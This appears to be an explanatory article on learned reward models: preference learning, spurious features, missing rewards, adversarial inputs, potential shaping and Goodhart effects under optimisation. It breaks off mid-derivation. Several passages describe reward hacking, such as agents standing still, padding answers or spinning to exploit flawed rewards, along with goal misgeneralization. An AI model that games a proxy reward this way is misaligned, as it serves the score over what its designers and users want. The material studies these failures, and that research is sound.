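# Spurious and Adversarial Features in Learned Reward Models

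## How reward models are learned and used

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. For chess or an arcade game, the designer can write the rule that produces the rewards. For many other tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule, so researchers learn one from data. The learned rule is called a reward model. It is a function, today almost always a neural network, that maps a description of what the agent did to a score, which reinforcement learning then uses as the reward.

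The true reward expresses what the designer or user wants. Experimenters usually know it in games and simulators, so they can measure how far a reward model departs from it. People with real tasks use reward models because they usually don't know the true reward.

### A small navigation task

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used a simple task in which an agent moves around a grid and tries to reach a goal block. The agent receives the grid as an 11-by-11 greyscale image. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise.

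The state is the image at one moment. An action is a move that leads to a new state, and a transition consists of the old state, the action and the new state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a segment or clip is a short stretch of one. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in every state.

The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

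$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9. If the agent gets a single reward of 1 at time step 4, the return is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, but if the reward arrives at step 9, the return is about 0.39. So an agent that maximises return takes the shorter route, even though the reward contains no term for speed.

A reward function can take in the new state alone, a state and an action, or a full transition, and the choice limits what it can compute. In the grid environment, the true reward depends on whether the agent now stands on a square where the previous image had a goal block. Computing it requires both the previous and new images, which Michaud and colleagues gave their reward model. For Atari games they supplied only the new state, but that state was a stack of the four latest frames, so it still included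 information about motion.

### Why anyone learns a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. A designer can write an approximation, but an agent may maximise it without doing what the designer intended. Alternatively, the agent can copy demonstrations, or an algorithm can infer the reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Neither method works when no person can demonstrate the behaviour, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. People can often still recognise a good attempt, and reward learning relies on that. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick) compares hand-designing a reward for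 a backflip to hand-coding the features of a spam filter, which works to some extent but not as well as learning from labelled examples.

Having a person assign every reward during training is impractical because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and then scores the rest of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and they taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour. This saves human time only if the reward model scores the remaining interactions well.

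### Fitting a reward to known labels

The most direct method is regression. The experimenter collects transitions, attaches the true reward to each, and trains the network to output that number. This requires knowing the true reward, in which case there is little practical need for a reward model, so its main use is as a diagnostic. Michaud and colleagues trained regression rewards on transitions from an expert policy. Their labels contained no human error or bias, and one would therefore expect a more faithful reward than human data could give. If such a model still computes the wrong thing, noisy labels are not the explanation. (The sample might be. An expert policy visits only part of what an environment contains.)

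Learning from comparisons can work better than regression even when perfect labels are available. Christiano and colleagues tested regression by having a program supply the true total reward of each clip and training the network to predict it by minimising squared error. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because reward sizes vary so much that the totals are hard to predict. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards and so in effect predicted only the sign, neither method was consistently better.

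### Pairwise preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

Most experiments on reward models use comparisons. People give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In Christiano and colleagues' setup, a contractor watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.

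To turn choices into a reward, researchers assume a model of how the choices come about. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend on hidden scores. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model and $\hat R(A)$ the sum of its outputs over every step of clip $A$. The probability that the person prefers $B$ to $A$ is then

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

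If $B$ has a return of 2 and $A$ has a return of 1, this gives $e^2/(e^1+e^2)$, or about 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising

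$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred clip} \succ \text{other clip})$$

In the example, the loss on the pair is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person preferred $B$, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if the person preferred $A$. The correction is also larger in the second case, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap in returns has size 0.73 rather than 0.27. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to further learning.

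Because only differences in reward count, comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 5 to the reward at every step leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent saw them. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people still make errors when one clip is plainly better. Finally, they averaged several networks, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons, and chose for labelling the pairs whose predictions varied most across the networks. This selection method was crude, and on some tasks it made results worse.

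With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. On Atari, which was harder, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons learned a good deal in most of the seven games, but sometimes less than they would have from the true reward.

In this literature, many of the labels come from a program that knows the true reward, compares the two returns and picks the larger. These synthetic labels are easy to produce, and experimenters can make them perfect or add a chosen amount of noise. They also leave out the peculiarities of human judgement, so results obtained with them are mostly evidence about the learning method and less about human labellers.

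Some methods learn a reward without scores or comparisons. They train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes an expert's observations from the agent's, and reward the agent for observations that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

### Ranked demonstrations

Labeling clips requires a person to be available while the agent trains. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which removes this requirement. T-REX uses the same Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model on a small set of demonstrations, all of which may be poor, ranked from worst to best. The hope is that whatever separates the bad demonstrations from the mediocre ones will also separate mediocre from good, so that an agent trained on the reward can do better than the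 best demonstration.

The ranking applies to whole trajectories, but the network must output a reward for every state. In the navigation task, suppose that one five-step trajectory ends on the goal, another never reaches it, and the label records only that the first is better. A reward model that assigns 1 to the goal square and 0 elsewhere fits that label, and so does one that assigns 0.2 to each of the five squares on the successful route. If both assign the same total to the failed trajectory, they have the same loss on this pair. Only other pairs can distinguish them, such as a pair with a failed trajectory that crosses some of the same squares. How the model spreads credit over time steps therefore depends on which trajectories are in the dataset. Short clips have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the credit for a two-second clip can be spread over only two seconds.

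A dozen demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images, so Brown and colleagues trained on pairs of short snippets cut from them. For most Atari games they drew 6,000 pairs, with each snippet between 50 and 100 observations long, and gave each pair the label of the trajectories it came from. Some of those labels are wrong because a bad game can contain a good passage, so the larger training set has less accurate labels, as Makiievskyi and colleagues note. On Atari, Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better trajectory to start no earlier in the game than the snippet from the worse one, which they found helped. They suggest that this rules out comparing a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, and that it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

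T-REX agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, more than doubling its score in four, and scored zero in the eighth, Hero. The demonstrations in that experiment were ranked by their true returns. When paid workers ranked them instead, between 63% and 88% of the pairwise labels agreed with the true order, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

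### Frozen and updated reward models

T-REX fits its reward model before reinforcement learning begins and then keeps it frozen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) likewise learn a reward from a fixed set of preferences, train a policy on it, and only then evaluate the policy on the true reward.

A reward model can be updated with new labels while the agent trains. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the agent acts and learns from the current reward model while a person compares clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model is retrained on all the comparisons so far. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a similar method as a repeating loop. An initially random policy generates trajectories, a labeller compares randomly chosen pairs of them, and the refitted reward then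 trains the next policy.

Updating the reward model during training helps because an improving policy reaches states that none of the early clips contained, and fresh labels cover them. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons gathered at the start of training, performance was poor, and they concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning. The drawbacks of updating are that people must keep comparing clips and that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less often over time, at about half the rate after twice as many time steps, and chose their reinforcement learning algorithms partly for their tolerance of a changing reward.

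A frozen reward model is useful to experimenters because the network whose test accuracy they report is the same one the agent then optimises. It is also a harsher condition, since nobody corrects the errors the agent finds during training. A failure with a frozen reward model is good evidence about that model, but weaker evidence about what would have happened with fresh labels.

### Reward models for language

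A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of one). Lambert (2025) describes the usual three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

The reward model here takes in a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ and returns one score, $r(x, y)$. It is typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard version in more detail. The network produces an output at every token, but training and use keep only the one at the final token and discard the rest. For a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response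 $y^l$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with a single score where the sum over steps used to be. Scores of 2 and 1 still give 0.73. What has gone is the division of credit inside the reward model: it judges the response as a whole, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to work out which tokens deserved the score. The loss also compares only responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for every prompt without changing it. A score of 3 on one question and 2 on another therefore needn't mean that the first answer is better.

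The comparisons come from human annotators, another language model with a suitable prompt, or both. The standard recipe uses a fixed dataset, so the reward model is frozen.

### Where learned rewards remain in use

Since 2025, a substantial part of language model training has used no reward model. If a task has a checkable answer, a program can assign the reward by running unit tests or comparing the answer with the known solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. It also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning prompts can all be checked by a program. The model's developers trained no reward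 model, partly to avoid the noise it would introduce.

Developers of more general models tend to combine checking programs with reward models. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA sent each sample to one or the other, depending on the task (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). On competitive programming problems, a solution earned 1 if it got full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. For chat, NVIDIA trained a separate specialist model, mainly with a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its evaluation, whereas older reward models only emit a number. The reward model compared each response with a fixed response from another developer's model and averaged the scores over a list of criteria. The chat specialist then supplied the training signal for 20%, and later 30%, of the prompts in the stage that merged the specialists into one model. The reasoning specialist's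 rewards for mathematics and science also depended partly on a language model, which judged whether the answers matched.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but it drops the conventional scalar reward model for other tasks. Instead, the language model being trained also serves as the judge, using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. The reward model is therefore no longer separate or frozen. The developers report that this approach needs only a small set of human annotations.

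Rubrics fall between a checker and a learned score, because the formula is transparent but its inputs come from a learned model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies a scheme in which a judge model answers yes or no for each criterion. The formula adds the weights of the criteria that apply and divides by the total positive weight. Suppose two desirable criteria have weights of 5 and 3, and an undesirable one has a weight of −2. A response that meets the first criterion but not the second, and also shows the undesirable behaviour, gets (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. It also finds that developers often document these practices only in part, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a given model's reward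 was learned.

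## What counts as a spurious feature, a missing reward and an adversarial input

A reward model can differ from the true reward in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. Researchers also use overlapping names for these errors. To tell them apart, it helps to start with where the training labels come from.

### The causal graph of a learned reward

Tien and colleagues use a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show how preference labels arise. The causal features $x$, such as whether the agent is at the goal in the navigation task, have an arrow to the true reward. The true reward and the labeller's noise and bias, $\eta$, both have arrows to the preference label. Nuisance features $z$, such as the colour of the floor, have no arrow to the true reward. Other features $u$ may affect the true reward but be missing from the reward model's input. For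 example, a person watching a robot feed a patient can see food fall off the spoon, but a reward model's input doesn't include this if it contains only the positions of the spoon and the mouth.

The learned reward $\hat r(x, z)$ can use a nuisance feature to predict the labels if that feature correlates with $x$, either because the two share a cause or because of how the data was collected. According to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), selective collection is common in preference data for language models and makes the true reward harder to recover. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who rate answers to their own questions. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and tend to prefer such answers. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices, without a record of who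 made them, may overrate jargon for lay readers.

Random labelling errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a shared bias does not. If most labellers favour confident answers whatever their content, the labels depend on confidence, and a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores predicts those labels correctly even though it is wrong about the true reward.

### Four kinds of error

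A spurious feature is a nuisance feature that correlates with the true reward in the training data. A reward model relies on it if changing that feature alone changes the score. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call this reliance reward confusion. In one of their tasks, an agent crosses a grid carrying a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded agents all walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success in the data, even though an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

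A missing reward is an error about a state. The true reward is higher or lower there than in a neutral state, but the reward model scores the two about the same. The definition needs a neutral state for comparison because preferences between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point. An unobserved feature $u$ can cause this error, and so can reliance on the wrong features. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied agents rewarded by a discriminator and found that a discriminator focused on irrelevant features gives the agent little information about the task. The same mistake therefore often involves both a spurious feature and a missing reward, because credit given to the wrong feature is no longer available for the right one.

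A reward model can also compute the wrong function of a relevant feature. Let $d$ be the distance in centimetres from a patient's mouth to a feeding robot's spoon, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Suppose the true reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. If nearly all the training data show the spoon approaching from the front, $-d$ fits just as well. Both functions give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth. When it is 10 cm behind, the true reward is still −10, but the learned reward is +10, higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. Tien and colleagues found an error of this kind in their feeding robot. Removing nuisance features from the input does not fix this error, because the true reward depends on distance.

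An input is adversarial if a search found it and the reward model misjudges it. The misjudgement may come from any of the errors above or from a quirk of the network that matches no feature a person would name. Because the true reward is unknown, the search usually maximises the learned reward alone, so it can return good inputs as well as overrated ones, and only the overrated ones are adversarial. Search also finds errors that random sampling misses. If one input in a million gets an absurdly high score, a test on 10,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss it, but an optimiser that follows the score upward may find it.

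Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, a simulated arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for a target. High speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the agent reached speeds far outside the range in those data. Tien and colleagues call the outcome reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has low test error but optimising it produces a policy that does badly on the true reward. The term names the result, which any of the four errors can cause.

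### Why the data cannot separate features that coincide

Suppose that $x$ and $z$ always have the same value in the training data. The argument that no training loss can then tell them apart has four premises:

1. The loss depends on the reward model only through the scores it gives to inputs in the data.
2. In every one of those inputs, $x = z$.
3. Two reward functions that agree whenever $x = z$ therefore give every input the same score, and so they have the same loss, whether the labels are numbers or comparisons.
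4. Many functions agree whenever $x = z$, including $x$ alone, $z$ alone and any weighted average of the two.

So something other than the labels must determine which of these functions the model learns. They all have the same test accuracy on held-out data from the same source, because $x = z$ there too. The functions disagree only on inputs where $x$ and $z$ differ, and a trained agent may reach such inputs.

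In a version of the navigation task, let the true reward be 1 for every step the agent spends at the goal. The recorded agents stand still when they are at the goal and nowhere else. Let $x$ be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, let $z$ be 1 when the agent stands still and 0 when it moves, and let the reward model be

$$\hat r = w_x\, x + w_z\, z$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Even when nothing goes wrong in training, fitting the true rewards by gradient descent with both weights starting at zero gives 0.5 and 0.5, because the two features are equal in every example, so each update changes both weights by the same amount.

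An agent optimises this reward in a 30-step episode that starts 20 steps from the goal. If it stands still at the start, it earns 0.5 on each of 30 steps, or 15. If it walks to the goal, it earns nothing for 20 steps and then 1 on each of the remaining 10, or 10. The learned reward therefore favours standing still, which has a true return of 0, and the regret is 10. In this episode, any weight above 1/3 on standing still produces the same behaviour. If the goal were only 5 steps away, walking there would earn 25 against 15 for standing still, so the agent would walk to the goal and nobody watching it would notice the error.

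### More data, regularisation and simplicity

A million more recordings of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, because they satisfy the same premises. But in the linear model, adding a single frame that shows the agent standing still away from the goal, labelled 0, leaves $w_x = 1$ and $w_z = 0$ as the only weights that fit perfectly.

Perfect coincidence is rare in practice, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat it separately from very strong correlation. No amount of data can separate the effects of two features that coincide perfectly, but enough data can if they only nearly coincide, though it may take a great deal. In the navigation task, suppose that one frame in a thousand shows an agent standing still elsewhere. The weights 0.5 and 0.5 then produce an error of 0.5 on that frame and none on the others. The average squared error is only 0.00025, which is small enough that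 a training run can easily stop there.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of strong correlation between features on a public dataset of language model answers scored for truthfulness and instruction following. They labelled pairs of answers with an artificial reward that weighted truthfulness by 1/4 and instruction following by 3/4, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, which is 0.63 in the full dataset. At a correlation of 0, the reward model correctly ranked 69.3% of unseen pairs from the same distribution and 64.5% of pairs from a test set in which the correlation was negative. At 0.9, accuracy was only slightly lower on the same distribution, at 67.6%, but almost seven points lower on the shifted test set, at 57.8%. Both features matter to this artificial reward, so the experiment tests how well a reward model learns their weights, but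 a purely spurious feature creates the same difficulty.

The share of exceptions needed varies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced a related error in game-playing policies by moving the goal object in 2% of training levels. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the goal was away from its usual place in about 10% of training levels, but standard preference learning still reached an average return of only 3.5. A method that selected recordings for comparison by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the reward reached 7.2.

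Regularisation, which penalises large weights or otherwise restricts the network, adds a preference among functions that fit equally well, but not necessarily for the causal feature. A small penalty on $w_x^2 + w_z^2$ selects 0.5 and 0.5 again, since an even split has the smallest sum of squares. If the input encodes standing still as 2 instead of 1, the best weights under the penalty are 0.2 and 0.4, so standing still earns 0.8 and being at the goal only 0.2. Żołna and colleagues similarly argue that strong regularisation of a discriminator makes the problem worse if the spurious feature is the easier one to use.

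A regulariser aimed at a particular nuisance feature can do better, but it still needs training data with some exceptions to the correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on preferences from two groups of labellers. One judged helpfulness on ordinary requests, and the other judged harmlessness on prompts meant to elicit harm. The reward models then had to judge each type of prompt by the other group's standard. One of the three architectures had an extra training objective that discouraged it from encoding the prompt type. When prompt type and standard coincided completely in training, all three scored just under 55% on the swapped cases, where guessing gives 50%. When the training data included some exceptions, all three improved, and the extra objective significantly raised accuracy.

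A preference for simple functions seems more promising, because "at the goal" is simpler than a weighted average of two features. But "standing still" is also a single feature, and it may be easier for a network to detect. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies will often be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because their features are simpler or because they provide reward more often.

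Michaud and colleagues found a case where the simpler function was the wrong one. Computing the true reward in their grid takes two images, but their reward model had learned a rule that uses only the newer image, something close to "output 0 if a goal block is visible, and 1 otherwise". This rule works because the agent hides the goal block when it covers it. Policies trained on the learned reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version of the grid with two goals. The error therefore does not count as reward misidentification under Tien and colleagues' definition.

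### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a reward function remains undetermined even with infinite data. Two reward functions are indistinguishable under a data source if they would generate exactly the same data. This ambiguity is harmless if all the indistinguishable reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy.

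For comparisons, their result is fairly encouraging. Suppose a labeller compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments infinitely often, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The data then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The mixture of fragment lengths fixes even the zero point. If the labeller compares only whole trajectories from the starting states, two freedoms remain. The reward of unreachable transitions can be anything, and one can add a term of the form

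$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward of each transition from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state and the same number to all starting states. This is called potential shaping. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so every trajectory's return changes by the same amount and the optimal policy stays the same.

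The problem in the standing-still example therefore comes from missing comparisons, not from the pairwise format. The theorem assumes that the labeller also compares clips of agents standing idle in the wrong place, but the recorded data contain no such comparisons. If the network is flexible enough, its score for such a clip is as unconstrained as the reward of an unreachable transition. The theorem also assumes that the model describes the labeller's errors exactly, which is not true of human labellers.

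Moving a reward to a new environment raises the same problem. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states are very different, the learned reward there depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others. Even small changes can cause the problem when the reward is learned from an expert's behaviour. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two states have the same expected value as rewards of 2 and 0, so the expert acts identically under both. If the action always leads to the second state in the new environment, it is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and 0 under the other.

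### Hand-written rewards and goal misgeneralization

A designer who wrote "one point for every step spent standing still" would get the same motionless agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term specification gaming for cases where the designer's specification has an unforeseen flaw. Whether the reward is hand-written or learned, the behaviour is reward hacking, because it scores high on the reward used in training and low on the true reward. Anyone can read the hand-written rule and correct it, but a fault in a reward model has to be found in the network's weights or inferred from its outputs, and correcting it usually takes new data.

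In goal misgeneralization, the reward used in training is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) defines this as an agent acting as if it were maximising some other reward $R'$ in both the training and test environments, when this looks the same as maximising the true reward $R$ only in training. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes agents that break down. The ambiguity described above now occurs in the policy, since two settings of the network's weights perform equally well in training and differently elsewhere. Inductive bias and random initialisation determine which one training produces.

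One can find out which component failed by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they substituted a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward. The reward function scored the behaviour correctly throughout, so the fault was in the policy. The motionless agent, however, gets 15 from its reward model, more than it would get for going to the goal, so the reward model is at fault. Goal misgeneralization also typically appears when the environment changes after training, whereas a faulty reward model can mislead the agent during training, because the agent reaches new states as it learns.

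The distinction between reward model failure and goal misgeneralization is less clear when an agent plans with an internal reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if this model has a systematic bias, improving the agent's predictions of what its actions will do can make its behavior worse, because it plans more competently toward the wrong goal. This looks like goal misgeneralization from the outside, but it has the same cause as the failures of a separate reward model.

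### The dashboard brake light

The best-known example of a spurious feature comes from work on copying a driver's actions, which involved no learned reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares a network trained on images of the road and dashboard with one trained on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the driver's recorded actions well, but the first drives worse despite having more information. It brakes only when the dashboard's brake indicator is lit, although braking is what turns the light on. The paper reports the same pattern in the game Pong, where a network given a symbol for the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

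Michaud and colleagues adapted the example to rewards. Human drivers brake for good reasons, and the light comes on when they do, so a reward model might learn to reward braking while the light is on. This case is hard because the connection between brake and light is perfectly reliable, in training and afterwards, while the connection between the light and danger on the road fails. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, which holds only as long as the driver brakes for hazards. An agent that optimises the learned reward can brake on an empty road to turn on the light and collect the reward, so looking for correlations that might break in a new city or a new car would miss the problem.

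An intervention would show that the light is a spurious feature. De Haan and colleagues observe that if someone switched the light on or off independently of the brake, the expert's driving wouldn't change. Similarly, one can edit the light in a recorded clip and ask a person whether the driving got better or worse.

### The length of an answer

Longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more, but the extra length can also add nothing useful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list length among the spurious features that learned rewards mistakenly rely on, but they also say conciseness can affect the true reward, with the best level differing between summaries and creative writing. So length has no fixed place in the causal graph. Tien and colleagues make the general point that a variable can be causal in one context and not in another.

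Even when length affects the true reward, a reward model can learn the wrong sign for that effect. Suppose the true reward is 2 for each relevant point in an answer, minus 1 for every hundred words the user has to read. If every answer in the training data uses a hundred words per point, an answer with three points has 300 words and a true reward of 6 − 3, or 3. A reward model that gives 1 per hundred words also scores this answer 3, and it fits all the other training answers equally well. But padding the answer to 600 words without adding a point lowers the true reward to 0 and raises the learned reward to 6.

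Padding is a useful test because it changes an answer's length but not its content. How to interpret the result depends on whose preferences define the true reward. If labellers pick the padded answer because it looks more thorough, a reward model that agrees with them captures their preferences correctly but not those of a user who wanted the shorter answer. A fixed penalty per word would remove the incentive to pad, but it would also give too little reward to a long answer when the question needs one, which is a missing reward.

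## When an error in the reward changes what the agent does

Reinforcement learning uses a reward only to rank policies by their return, so an error in a reward model matters only if it changes which policies rank highest. The size of the error does not reliably predict whether this happens. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number, or by the negative of that number, gives two rewards that are almost equal at every transition but rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a million changes its values enormously but leaves the ranking the same, because every return grows by the same factor.

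### Changes that preserve the best policy

Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition, is a less obvious change that does no harm. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it preserves the optimal policies for any bounded potential $\Phi$. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory with the usual discount:

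$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes: each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it again, so only the two ends remain. With $\gamma$ below 1, the first of these shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The second depends on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so no policy gains on another. (In an episode that stops after finitely many steps the first term stays, but it does no harm if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end.)

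In the navigation task, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. An agent five steps away then gets a bonus of 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4 for stepping closer and 0.5 for standing still. The bonus for doing nothing doesn't favor standing still over walking to the goal, because both earn the same total after discounting. Standing still forever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and walking to the goal earns 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also add up to 5 when discounted. Which behavior is better therefore depends on the true reward at the goal.

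A bonus that doesn't come from a potential has no such protection. Suppose the agent gets 1 for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away. By stepping back and forth forever, it earns 1 every other step, for a discounted return of 5.26. If the episode ends at the goal, walking straight there earns only 4.75, including the goal's own reward of 1. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to this cause. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, potential shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of future returns. It therefore changes where learning starts but not what the agent should learn.

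*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount, so one can replace a learned reward with a simpler equivalent before plotting it. Any other added term changes the optimal policy for some reward in some environment. If the environment is fixed, redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as the expected reward stays the same.

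### A small error that ruins the policy

Suppose a reward model is exact on 99.9% of the states in a test sample and overestimates the reward by 10 on the other 0.1%. Its mean absolute error is only 0.01. In a test on random pairs of states, about 0.2% of pairs contain an overrated state, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly.

Now suppose the true reward is at most 1 per step, and is 0 in the overrated states, which the model scores at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns the true maximum at every step has a return of 10. An agent that stays in an overrated state has a learned return of 100. Even if it needs 20 steps to get there and earns nothing on the way, its learned return is 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12. The policy with the higher learned return therefore has a true return of 0, and its regret is 10, the maximum possible.

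The test error averages over the states in the sample, but the agent's return depends on the states the agent visits. A state that is easy to reach can still be rare in the sample if the policies that produced the sample had no reason to visit it.

### Optimisation as a search for overestimates

The example would be less worrying if agents came across overrated states only by bad luck. There is a general argument that they don't:

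1. Training searches a very large set of policies for the one with the highest learned return.
2. A policy's learned return is its true return plus an error, which can be positive or negative.
3. The search has access only to the sum, so a point of error counts as much as a point of true return.
4. The error differs from policy to policy.

The winning policy is therefore likely to have a larger error than a typical one, even if the errors average zero over all policies. Suppose one policy has a true return of 7 and no error, while a hundred others have a true return of 5 and each has an independent 5% chance of an error above 2. There is then a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) that at least one of the hundred scores higher than the better policy.

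The expected true reward of the selected option depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a random choice among all options whose learned reward exceeds some threshold, assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are more common than any exponential allows, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true reward falls back to that of an option picked blindly. In this second case, a very high score probably comes mostly from error, just as a combined fortune of a billion dollars between two people probably belongs mostly to one of them.

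### Why underestimates are harder to notice

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its learned expected return. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*)$,

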